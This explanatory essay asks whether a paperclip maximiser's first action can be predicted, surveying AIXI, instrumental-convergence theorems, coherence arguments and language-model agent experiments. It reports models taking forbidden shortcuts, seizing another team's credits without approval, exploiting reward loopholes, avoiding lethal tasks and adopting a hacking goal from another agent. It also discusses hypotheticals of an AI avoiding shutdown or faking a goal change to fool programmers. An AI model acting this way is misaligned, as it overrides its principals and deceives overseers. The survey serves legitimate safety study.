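One participant asked whether it was wise to build a working AIXI variant, saying that such systems would be sociopathic because of how they are built. AIXI Labs replied that it would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it.

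### What language models do when they have a goal

A language model can describe how a paperclip maximiser would take over the steel industry because people have written about it, so its description is weak evidence of what the model itself would do with a real factory. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that role-play tests make it hard to tell a model's own tendencies from those of a character it is playing, and that models can reason about whether they are being tested. The better experiments give a model controls to operate and record what it does with them.

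Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, put two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in charge of simple simulations. Each model ran each simulation ten times for 100 steps. At every step, the model received the full history and a separate score for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

When the task was to keep a single quantity near a target, both models mostly succeeded. With two quantities, they often behaved sensibly for a while and then pushed one far beyond its target. By step 99 of one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units at a time, and a quantity that should have stayed near 100 was almost 11,000 too high. In another simulation, each model had to divide up to ten units per step between two stocks and keep them balanced. In one run, GPT-4o mini divided the units equally at first, but by step 6 it was putting all ten into the same stock. It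 ended with 1,105 units in one stock and 125 in the other, although its instructions included a hint about balance.

The first action in these runs did not indicate how they would end. In two other runs that ended with one quantity growing out of control, GPT-4o mini first added nothing to either quantity, which was correct because both were on target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisers such as the paperclip maximiser. The resemblance is partial, because the models were doing badly by the scoring rules they had been given. At step 99 of the first run, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points for the units it added and lost more than 100,000 for being far above the target. An agent that maximised its total score would have stopped adding units. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may drift into repeating the pattern of their own earlier replies, or may fall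 back on maximising when they are uncertain. The published runs are selected examples without overall rates, so they don't show how often this happens. Both models date from 2024.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested what models do when a task in a simulation could kill them. Almost all of them completed a journey north when the route was safe. When the route crossed lethal poison zones, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the task 33.3% of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed it every time.

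The paper interprets the refusals as a survival instinct that stronger goal-directed behaviour can override. But an agent that cared only about the task might also turn back, since it can't finish if it dies. A paperclip maximiser would enter the poison zone or avoid it depending on its chance of getting through and how many paperclips it could make on the other side. The completion rates alone don't distinguish a model that values survival from one that expects to fail.

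Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used more realistic tasks. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The model can reduce the service's resource use and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Ten models each did seven such tasks in eight versions, three times per version, for 1,680 runs in total. After each run, a program checked the state of the computer to see whether the model had taken the shortcut.

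The models took the forbidden shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, taking it in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Blocking the official route, which left the shortcut as the only way to complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, though most runs still did not include it. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

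An agent that cared only about finishing the task would have taken the shortcut whenever the official route was blocked, unless it expected to be stopped. The increase suggests that usefulness influences what models do, but other things, such as their instructions, usually matter more. These tasks can also be completed, unlike a paperclip maximiser's, so the results provide little evidence about what a model would do if told to make as many of something as it could.

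### Are they maximisers at all?

In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue that language models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind". They expect the models' goals to roughly resemble human ones, because the models learn by imitating human text. They find it hard to imagine GPT-5 fetching some paperclips for a user and then consuming the world to keep recounting them.

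They are less confident about reasoning models, which have a second stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. This training is closer to how AlphaZero learned to win board games than to imitation, and they think it may bring back the strange behaviour that older arguments about AI predicted. The essay *power seeking agents will likely be developed* describes today's models as still largely simulators of the text they learned from, but it similarly predicts that reinforcement learning on long tasks will turn them into agents that choose actions for their consequences.

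Some experiments support the idea that rewards push models in this direction. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with hidden loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a cooperative opponent. It learned to defect, and then became more selfish in other tests, such as deciding how to share money with someone else. Another of the tests was a personality questionnaire, which measures how a model describes itself rather than how it acts.

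These results show that training can make a model better at getting a particular reward and change its behaviour elsewhere, but not that the trained model tries to increase one quantity in every situation, as a paperclip maximiser does. A model that learned to exploit a loophole in one game may only have learned a habit that increased its reward in that game.

The two-button factory would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could tell a model that it has three steps and should make as many clips as possible, then vary the stated probability that BUILD works. A maximiser that believed the figure would press first if it was below 50% and build first if it was above, however the experimenter worded the instructions. A model imitating a sensible factory manager might build at 40% or press at 60%, and might change its answer if BUILD were renamed UPGRADE.

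## What can be predicted about a paperclip maximiser without knowing its first action?

People who know a paperclip maximiser's goal can often predict roughly where its actions will lead and what it will need along the way, even if they can't predict any particular action. Yudkowsky has often made this point with chess. A novice can't say what a much stronger opponent will play next, but can be almost certain of losing. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use the same comparison to answer critics who call superintelligent machines inherently unpredictable.

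In chess, the evidence for such a prediction is a record of past games. Ratings summarise that record, and under the usual Elo formula a player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect a score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula works without any information about openings. A champion could beat a novice after almost any of the twenty legal first moves, so being sure of the result rules out very few of them. The prediction is more informative near the end of a game. If one move gives checkmate and every other move loses, anyone who expects the champion to win can also name the move.

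No paperclip maximiser has a rating or a record of past results, so anyone predicting that one will succeed has to assume that it is good at getting paperclips in the world it is actually in, and that nobody there can stop it. Assuming that it makes the best choices given its beliefs is not enough, because those beliefs may be wrong. The AIXI agent made the best choice given its beliefs when it waited in the corner of a grid to avoid traps it believed might be there, but the grid had no traps.

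### Means that suit almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would try to preserve themselves, keep their present goals and gather resources. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". A paperclip maximiser would have them because it would expect to make fewer paperclips if something destroyed it, changed its goal or left it short of steel.

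Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence in 2012. Some things would improve an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He presents convergence as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. The others are to know what goal competent designers gave it and, if it is a digital copy of a person, to know what that person wanted. Convergence is most useful when the goal is unknown. A paperclip maximiser's goal is known, so one can ask directly whether more steel would lead to more paperclips.

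The prediction that a paperclip maximiser will gain resources is more useful for identifying its first action when a single action has a larger effect. In the factory with a reliable BUILD button, one signal adds to the agent's resources, so BUILD is the likely first action. At the text terminal, typing the O of ORDER STEEL brings in no more steel than typing the B of BUY STEEL, so the prediction doesn't favour either letter.

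An agent also won't always try to get what would be useful to have. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take. Similarly, a second press would be useful to the agent in the uncertain factory, but BUILD may be too unlikely to work for the agent to choose it.

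*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Bostrom writes of raising the chances that the agent realises its goal, which suits a goal that one either achieves or misses. A paperclip maximiser never finishes, so "promote" is more naturally read as raising the expected number of paperclips. The two readings can conflict. In the first factory example, the untested machine setting raised the expected number from 100 to 300 but lowered the chance of getting any paperclips from 100% to 30%.

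### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the claim about resources mathematically. Their toy world consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent acts in all the regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent knows exactly what each action would do, and it chooses a plan whose final state has the highest total utility across the regions.

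Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one of the regions, and some course of action there yields more resources than it uses. If the extra resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, then every best plan takes resources from that region. The theorem still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

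Their worked example, the Bit Universe, represents each region as a row of bits. In each step, the agent can burn one bit per region, which destroys the bit and releases a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

Each 1 in the agent's factory stands for a paperclip. The factory starts as 000, and the region next door starts as 101, a pattern that matters to the people who live there but not to the agent. The agent has no energy, so to make three paperclips it must burn all three of its neighbours' bits. Every best plan therefore burns them all, but the order doesn't matter, so the agent could equally well burn any of the three first. It could also start by doing nothing, because only the final state counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect such ties, and write of agent A's best strategies,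 "We don't specify which one A chooses".

A real paperclip maximiser would care about every region that could hold a paperclip. In the Bit Universe, such a region ends up with at most one 0. If two remained, the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1. Everything else in the region is either a paperclip or spent fuel. The neighbours lose their pattern in this case too.

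This model covers a single fixed goal, such as having as many paperclips as possible at the end. It predicts what becomes of each region but not the agent's first action. It also assumes that the agent has complete knowledge and unlimited computing power, that it stands outside the world, and that taking resources yields at least as much as it uses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the last assumption is hard to deny for Earth, where each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. They accept that their model is not suited to predicting when an agent with limited powers would start behaving like this.

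### A vote among goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask instead how many goals favour an action. In their setting, a world has finitely many states, the agent knows the rules for moving between them, and a reward function gives each state a number.

For example, suppose an agent's first action is either OFF, which leads to a state it can never leave, or ON, which lets it choose among three other permanent states. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four permanent states in 24 ways. OFF is the best first action in the six cases where its state has the highest reward, and ON is best in the other eighteen.

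The proof starts with any reward function that favours OFF and exchanges the reward on the OFF state with the reward on one of the states that ON can reach. The new function favours ON. Among all the rearranged versions of a reward function, therefore, at least as many favour ON as favour OFF. The general theorem applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of the futures available after another, and the agent has no other way to reach them. The first action is then best for at least as many rearranged versions as the second.

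A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. These agents tend to end up where they have more permanent states, or repeating cycles of states, to choose from. A shut-down agent has only one permanent state, so most of the rearranged goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to uncertainty about them. This is true in a limited sense. If we take a function that counts paperclips and rearrange which of the four states gets which number, at least half of the versions that favour one action over the other will favour ON. But only one of the 24 versions counts paperclips, and it may be one of those that favour OFF. For example, if the three states reached by ON contain 10, 20 and 30 paperclips, and the OFF state contains 40 because engineers will make the agent's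 casing into paperclips, the paperclip maximiser switches itself off.

At the fork, the theorem does tell us something about a first action, but only the share of possible goals that would lead to it. The result about endless futures concerns where agents end up, and Turner and colleagues warn that it doesn't determine which actions take them there.

The action that gains the most power can be the wrong choice for most goals. "Power" here means, roughly, the best result the agent could get, averaged over many possible goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is best for only a third of goals.

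A choice between two workshops shows how this can happen. A general workshop can make paperclips, pins or tacks. A simpler one opens a day earlier but can make only pins or tacks. Suppose the agent values each product at an independent random number between 0 and 1 and has a very long horizon. The highest of three such numbers averages 3/4 and the highest of two averages 2/3, so the general workshop gives more power. But two-thirds of goals rank pins or tacks highest, and agents with those goals save a day by choosing the simpler workshop. A paperclip maximiser chooses the general workshop because only it can make paperclips.

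### An agent with random desires

Gallow is more sceptical. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Each possible course of events gets a random value, independent of the others, and none is favoured in advance. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans, even if only one involves gathering resources.

Gallow does find some weaker biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance, at least if the random values follow a bell curve. A gamble's value averages good and bad results, so it is less often extreme than the value of a certain result, and less often the highest. In many simple decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, because a future Sia with other desires might choose something the present Sia doesn't want.

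The third bias is towards actions that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia is shown five prizes, one a day in a known order, and must take exactly one. Each is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is an 80% chance that it waits on the first day. But if the prizes are boxes of 500, 400, 300, 200 and 100 paperclips, a paperclip maximiser takes the first box.

A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In Gallow's game of Russian roulette, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so Sia is likely to play.

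There are two reasons to be careful with Gallow's conclusion. First, even if two plans are equally likely to be the better one, two *first actions* may not be, because one action may begin far more of the plans that turn out best. The third bias captures part of this effect. Second, the conclusion assumes that the values are independent. A paperclip maximiser values a world with a million paperclips almost exactly as much as a world with a million and one, whereas Sia's values for those worlds are unrelated. Real goals probably resemble the paperclip maximiser's in this respect, and agents with such goals may have more use for general tools than Sia has.

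In the three-step factory with a reliable BUILD, the best first action depends heavily on the goal. Plans that start with PRESS can end with 1, 2 or 3 clips, and plans that start with BUILD can end with 0, 2 or 4. Suppose an agent cares only about the total, but gives each total from 0 to 4 a random value. PRESS is the only best first action if its favourite total is 1 or 3, BUILD is the only best one if it is 0 or 4, and either will do if it is 2. The agent is therefore no more likely to start with BUILD than with PRESS. But an agent that always prefers a higher total starts with BUILD. Gallow's probabilities measure ignorance of the goal, so they are no longer useful once the goal is known to be paperclips.

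### Power as a wider choice of gambles

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence under weaker assumptions about random goals. He assumes only that the distribution of goals is symmetric across outcomes, allows every range of utilities, and gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent to everything. The values of different outcomes need not be independent.

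He calls a set of probabilities for the final outcomes a lottery. Each action leaves the agent with a range of lotteries to choose from, and a wider range means more power. He gives four precise definitions of "wider". The last column of the table applies his reasoning to an agent that wants only paperclips, when the outcomes differ in the number of paperclips.

| The more powerful situation offers | An agent with a random goal | A paperclip maximiser |
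|---|---|---|
| All the other's lotteries and more | Is more likely to choose it than the other | Never does worse by choosing it |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Is almost certain to choose it | Always chooses it |
| All the other's lotteries and more, once some outcomes have traded places | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other | May choose either |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction, once some outcomes have traded places | Is more likely to choose it than the other | May choose either |

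The second row does predict a first action for a fixed goal. Suppose a factory will end up with no clips, a thousand or a million, each with probability 1/3, and the agent can start by taking a control that lets it move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. A paperclip maximiser takes the control to make a million clips more likely. An agent that hated paperclips would also take it, but would move the probability towards no clips.

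However, Tarsney says that real agents will rarely, if ever, face choices like this, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. The result is also little help at the text terminal, because typing O or B leaves the agent with almost the same power. It can still delete either letter and write whatever it likes.

He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of random agents in general. Which kind of power is more attractive can depend on the shape of the utility function. Suppose the possible outcomes are no clips, a thousand, a million and a billion. One action lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

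If utility is proportional to the number of clips, the agent should raise the probability of a billion clips, which is worth about 500 million clips, while ruling out zero is worth about 334 million. If the designers instead chose a bounded utility function, $n/(n+10)$ for $n$ clips, a thousand clips are almost as good as a billion. Ruling out zero is then worth 0.997, and raising the probability of a billion is worth only 0.83. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "hard to please" and the second "easy to please". The maximiser's first action depends on which kind the designers have built.

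Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power makes nearly every goal easier to achieve, and an agent might take large risks to get it. In a world of many rivals, where seeking power uses up resources and is dangerous, he expects it to predict relatively little. A newly started agent that has never seen what its buttons do is far from having near-absolute power, so this prediction is mainly about its later behaviour.

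### Would it protect its own goal?

Bostrom thinks that for software agents, which can copy themselves and switch bodies, keeping their final goal is even more fundamental than survival. If a paperclip maximiser started to want thumbtacks, it would probably make fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that deliberately changes its goal. It realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but it would break the promise as soon as it was safe, and they would probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

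An example with invented numbers shows why rewriting its own goal could be the agent's best action. Suppose the programmers can inspect the goal. If the agent keeps it, there is a 90% chance that they will switch the agent off before it makes anything and a 10% chance that it will make a million clips, for an expected 100,000. If it rewrites the goal, there is a 95% chance that they will leave it running and it will make 400,000 clips, for an expected 380,000. A paperclip maximiser would therefore rewrite its goal, possibly as its first action, and would then no longer be a paperclip maximiser.

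Miller and colleagues also imagine an agent that expects to meet enemies. It visibly changes its goal so that it strongly dislikes green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

They give three conditions that probably cover most such cases. The agent must expect changing its goal to serve the old goal better, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its goal. An agent that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would not have this reason to change. An agent that could fake the change would rather fake it. In the example above, fooling the programmers would raise the expected number of clips to 950,000, so the programmers have good reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

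One change of goal can also lead to another. In a further story, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their new standards the extra thumbtacks are worth it. The former paperclip maximiser ends up trying to rid the universe of paperclips. To prevent this, it should have made its first change only on the condition that any later change also be good by its original goal.

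Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that they never claimed an agent would always protect its goal. Bostrom's 2012 paper listed exceptions, including an agent that adopts a new goal so that others can trust it to keep its side of a bargain. The paperclip maximiser in the story also decides by counting paperclips, and Miller and colleagues agree that an agent judges a possible new goal by its old one. They present their case as a counterexample to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, in which more or less any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in any environment. They accept the weaker version, in which each combination is possible in some environment.

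This reply saves the thesis but makes the prediction less useful, because predicting whether a paperclip maximiser will still want paperclips tomorrow requires knowing who else is around, how powerful they are and what they can see of its goal.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This dispute matters less for the idealised paperclip maximiser, because by definition it scores "change my goal" by expected paperclips, like any other action, and the score will usually be low.

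Whether the agent needs a new goal to make itself trustworthy also depends on whether it can stick to a plan. In Gallow's example, an agent called Sia wants only paperclips. Sia first chooses whether to give away 90 clips, and later chooses whether to give away one. A predictor that is never wrong has already given Sia 100 clips if it expected Sia to give away the one. Before the second choice, Sia learns what the predictor expected, but only if it kept the 90.

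Suppose Sia follows evidential decision theory. Once it knows the prediction, it will refuse to give away another clip, because doing so is no longer evidence of an award. If Sia works backwards from what its later self will choose, which Gallow describes as the orthodox approach, it sees that keeping the 90 clips will leave it with nothing. It therefore gives up 90 clips to avoid learning the prediction, later gives away one more, and ends up with 9. If Sia can instead choose the best overall plan and stick to it, it keeps the 90, gives away one clip despite knowing the prediction, and ends up with 99.

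The two versions of Sia have the same goal and decision theory, but only one starts by giving away 90 paperclips. An agent of the second kind could also keep a promise to its programmers without rewriting its goal, though they would still need a way to check that it was that kind of agent.

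## Does calling a system an expected-utility maximiser rule out any behaviour?

Calling a system an expected-utility maximiser does not by itself rule out any behaviour, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. The description rules out some behaviour only when it also limits what the utility can depend on, as the word "paperclip" does, and specifies what the agent believes.

### A utility function for anything

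A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot actually does after a given history and 0 to anything else, because the robot always gets the highest possible score. The same method works for a thermostat, a chess champion or a machine that melts down paperclips.

The recipe has to give a score of 0 to a machine's first departure from its actual behaviour and to every step after that. Suppose the machine could run for ten steps but always switches itself off in the second, so it scores 2. If steps after a departure could still score, the machine would score 9 by skipping the switch once and then going back to its usual behaviour, and its actual behaviour would no longer be the best.

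An early commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, complained that this trick makes talk of utility functions tautological. The commenter also hadn't seen anyone formally define "number of paperclips in the universe". A paperclip count would be informative, unlike the twitching robot's exact utility function, but nobody has defined that count in a way that works in every world.

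The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah later turned the trick into an argument against a common line of thought, which says that advanced AI will maximise expected utility and will therefore be dangerous. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out Shah's argument roughly as follows:

1. Any sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility.
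2. Knowing that a system maximises expected utility therefore implies nothing about how it will behave.
3. In particular, it doesn't imply that the system is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, in which a system gathers resources and pursues similar ends in different situations.
4. Some behaviour is harmless, so the label alone can't imply danger.

The theorems about power-seeking in the previous section are consistent with this because they add assumptions about which goals are likely. Tarsney says that expected-utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

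### Two choices no paperclip maximiser could make

The main reply is that people who talk about a paperclip maximiser mean an agent whose utility depends only on paperclips, unlike the twitching robot's. This restriction rules out some behaviour, even if the designers replace the plain count with another function of the number of clips, such as the bounded ones discussed earlier.

Suppose an observer sees an agent make two choices, and the agent believes the stated odds.

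- Offered 100 clips for certain or a 30% chance of 1,000, it takes the 100.
- Offered a 10% chance of 100 clips or a 2% chance of 1,000, it takes the 2% chance.

Let $u(n)$ be the utility of $n$ clips, with $u(0) = 0$. The first choice maximises expected utility only if $u(100) \ge 0.3\,u(1{,}000)$. The second does so only if $0.02\,u(1{,}000) \ge 0.1\,u(100)$, which means $u(100) \le 0.2\,u(1{,}000)$. These conditions can't both hold if 1,000 clips are better than none. With the bounded function $n/(n+K)$, the first choice requires $K$ to be at most 350, and the second requires it to be at least 800. If utility is proportional to the number of clips, the first choice is a mistake on its own.

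Without the condition about beliefs, both choices could be sensible, because the agent might think the 30% gamble would succeed only 5% of the time. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that restricting the utility function doesn't make the label "expected-utility maximiser" informative if the agent may have any beliefs at all. This is a serious gap for the first action, since the agent's beliefs at that point come largely from its prior.

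Economists have a general test for agents that want more than one thing. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using it on AI systems. Suppose an agent has $10 a day to spend on paperclips and tacks.

| Day | Price of a clip | Price of a tack | What it buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 clips, 4 tacks | $8 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 clips, 2 tacks | $8 |

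On each day the agent could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left for more. If its utility depends only on the numbers of clips and tacks, and it always wants more of both, the first day shows that it prefers the basket with four tacks, and the second shows that it prefers the other one. No such utility function fits both purchases. According to Afriat's theorem, a result from 1967, some such function does fit whenever the purchases contain no contradiction of this kind, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. (A paperclip maximiser would never buy a tack at all, unless it could turn tacks into clips or sell them.)

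One index measures how far an observer would have to shrink the agent's budgets in the calculation to remove the contradictions. The agent in the table scores 0.8, where 1 is perfect consistency. Andrews cites experiments in which GPT-3.5, an early language model, averaged more than 0.997 on choices between two goods. These tests used relatively few budgets, and richer tests might reveal more contradictions. The index also doesn't measure whether the agent's goal is good.

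### Would a capable agent have to be a maximiser?

A separate argument is that any sufficiently capable agent would behave as an expected-utility maximiser, because otherwise it would accept sure losses. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts with the example of a pizza customer who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The customer has a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. Given these preferences, the customer then swaps pineapple for onions and onions for mushrooms, both for free, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less.

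Inconsistent exchange rates have the same effect. In an Arbital example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than if she hadn't traded. No fixed value of an orange in apples makes all three trades sensible, because she gave four apples for each orange she got and accepted fewer for each one she gave up.

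Mathematicians have proved many coherence theorems. Roughly, these show that an agent that avoids such self-defeating choices must act as though it gave everything a consistent value and weighted those values by probabilities. The theorems don't determine what the agent values, so it could want paperclips or want to destroy them.

Bales divides the argument about capable AI into three premises and rejects all of them. The first is that an agent can be led into a sure loss if it violates any of the four axioms of expected-utility theory. *Completeness* requires the agent to be able to compare any two prospects. *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences like the pizza customer's. *Independence* requires an agent that prefers one prospect to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect. The agent that made the two inconsistent choices about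 gambles violates this axiom.

The premise fails for the fourth axiom, *continuity*. It requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, and keep B if the chance of C is high enough. An agent that violated it might pay a penny to avoid any risk of shutdown, however small. That is odd, but the agent gets a lower risk of shutdown for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss. Bales thinks continuity may be a reasonable simplifying assumption, but doesn't claim that an AI would have to satisfy it.

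The second premise is that advanced AI will not be open to sure losses. Bales notes that successful companies let their boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a majority prefers each plan to the next and the last to the first. This does the company little harm unless somebody notices the circle and can exploit it. Consistent preferences also don't protect against a swindler who lies. Making every preference consistent takes a great deal of computation and effort, which developers could use to improve the system in other ways.

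These computing demands don't limit the idealised paperclip maximiser, which has unlimited computing power. But it is a maximiser by definition, so no argument is needed to show that it is one. The argument was supposed to apply to machines that people might build, and the demands do limit those machines.

The third premise is that knowing an AI acts as an expected-utility maximiser helps to predict what it will do. Bales returns to the triviality argument. An agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. It looks exploited, but it may prefer a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. An outsider who doesn't know what the agent cares about can't prove that it has made a mistake.

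A weaker claim remains. Bales expects such considerations to push advanced AI towards behaving more like an expected-utility maximiser, particularly in situations it often meets or in which people could exploit it. Predicting anything further requires separate evidence about the AI's goals.

### Caring about how it acts

Utility functions that depend on actions can also have a practical use. A 2026 LessWrong post argues that developers could use them to build capable agents that obey rules and can't be led into sure losses. In its example from finance, a reference agent cares only about profit. A second agent scores 1 if it copies the reference agent's trade when that trade would be legal, or makes no trade when it would be illegal. Anything else scores 0.

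The second agent turns down illegal profits, but by its own standard it loses nothing, so the argument from sure losses gives it no reason to change. A designer could also build an agent that copies a paperclip maximiser instead of the profit-seeker. This agent would take the paperclip maximiser's first action if the rules allowed it, and otherwise do nothing. Both the paperclip maximiser and its copier maximise expected utility, so we can't tell which of them a system is just from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

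According to the post, building such an agent might take two training runs, one for the profit-seeker and one for its imitator, but this wouldn't help if the profit-seeker were dangerous enough to kill people before anyone could train the imitator.

A commenter on Shah's essay recently objected that training would eliminate strange preferences about histories. Training usually grades an agent on results, so an agent that runs in circles would score poorly even if it prefers to do so. Another commenter replied that this is a legitimate but additional argument. It gives a reason to expect trained agents to care about outcomes, which the coherence theorems merely assume. The second commenter is right that the argument is separate. The objection also depends on how developers train their systems, because training that graded conduct as well as profit could favour the law-abiding trader.

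### Likely behaviour and useful descriptions

Grace accepts that the coherence theorems don't strictly exclude any behaviour, but argues that they can still make some behaviour more likely. Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades for $2 more to get morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it had for $5.

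If the program wants a good membership and also wants to save money, it is wasting money by its own standards, so the program, its developers and its users all have reasons to reform it. An observer could instead suppose that the program enjoys this exact sequence of deals. But Grace expects reform to produce a less wasteful version of the same assistant, which would pursue its goals more effectively, rather than a program that has come to enjoy the sequence.

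This answers the triviality argument if the program has something inside it that counts as a preference, separate from its behaviour. Grace admits it isn't obvious that every system does. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure towards consistency is, and observes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans consistent.

Another reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, discusses when it is useful to describe a system as a maximiser. Nobody can write down the twitching robot's utility function without already knowing how it twitches, so the function can't help anyone predict the robot's first action. A program that prints "twitch" over and over makes equally good predictions and is much shorter than one that models the whole world and searches for the best twitch. By contrast, assuming that a chess program is trying to win usually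 saves a lot of work.

On this proposal, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximiser. Which program is shortest depends partly on the programming language, as it does for AIXI's prior. A looser version of the proposal depends only on which description works best for the person making the prediction. Shah objected that an argument for danger based on this version would also apply to laptops, because many people find it easiest to think of their laptops as pursuing goals, yet they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world.

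### A maximiser from the moment it is switched on?

Another LessWrong essay objects that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* mostly imagines an AI that has fixed goals from the moment it starts running and pursues them ruthlessly. Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, and training may or may not lead it to pursue anything.

If so, "the first action of a paperclip maximiser" may not describe any real event. A system that gradually became a paperclip maximiser during training would have produced a vast number of outputs beforehand, and there might be no particular output at which it became one, just as there is no day on which a child becomes an adult.

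A system can also acquire a goal after its training has ended. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent. In a case like this, it is natural to start counting from the first action after the system acquires the goal. But the system has already been trained and may have done a lot of other work, so this action is very different from the first action of an AIXI with an empty history.

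Defenders of the maximiser model reply that it was never meant to describe how an AI works inside or how it begins. One commenter on the essay calls AIXI a model of how an AI would behave if it acted optimally, and expects real systems to come closer to it as they get smarter. The commenter argues that contradictory desires waste effort, so a capable system gradually resolves them, much as children who follow whichever desire is strongest at the moment grow into adults who can stick to a plan.

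This reply preserves the model as a prediction about very capable systems, but makes it less suited to predicting their first action. If systems become maximisers by removing their inconsistencies over time, the model should fit their later actions better than their earliest ones.

The evidence on whether more capable systems are more consistent is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measures whether language models' preferences between outcomes fit a utility function. According to Andrews's summary of the paper, larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. Andrews also cites a 2026 study that found widespread violations, but fewer in models that reasoned more before answering.

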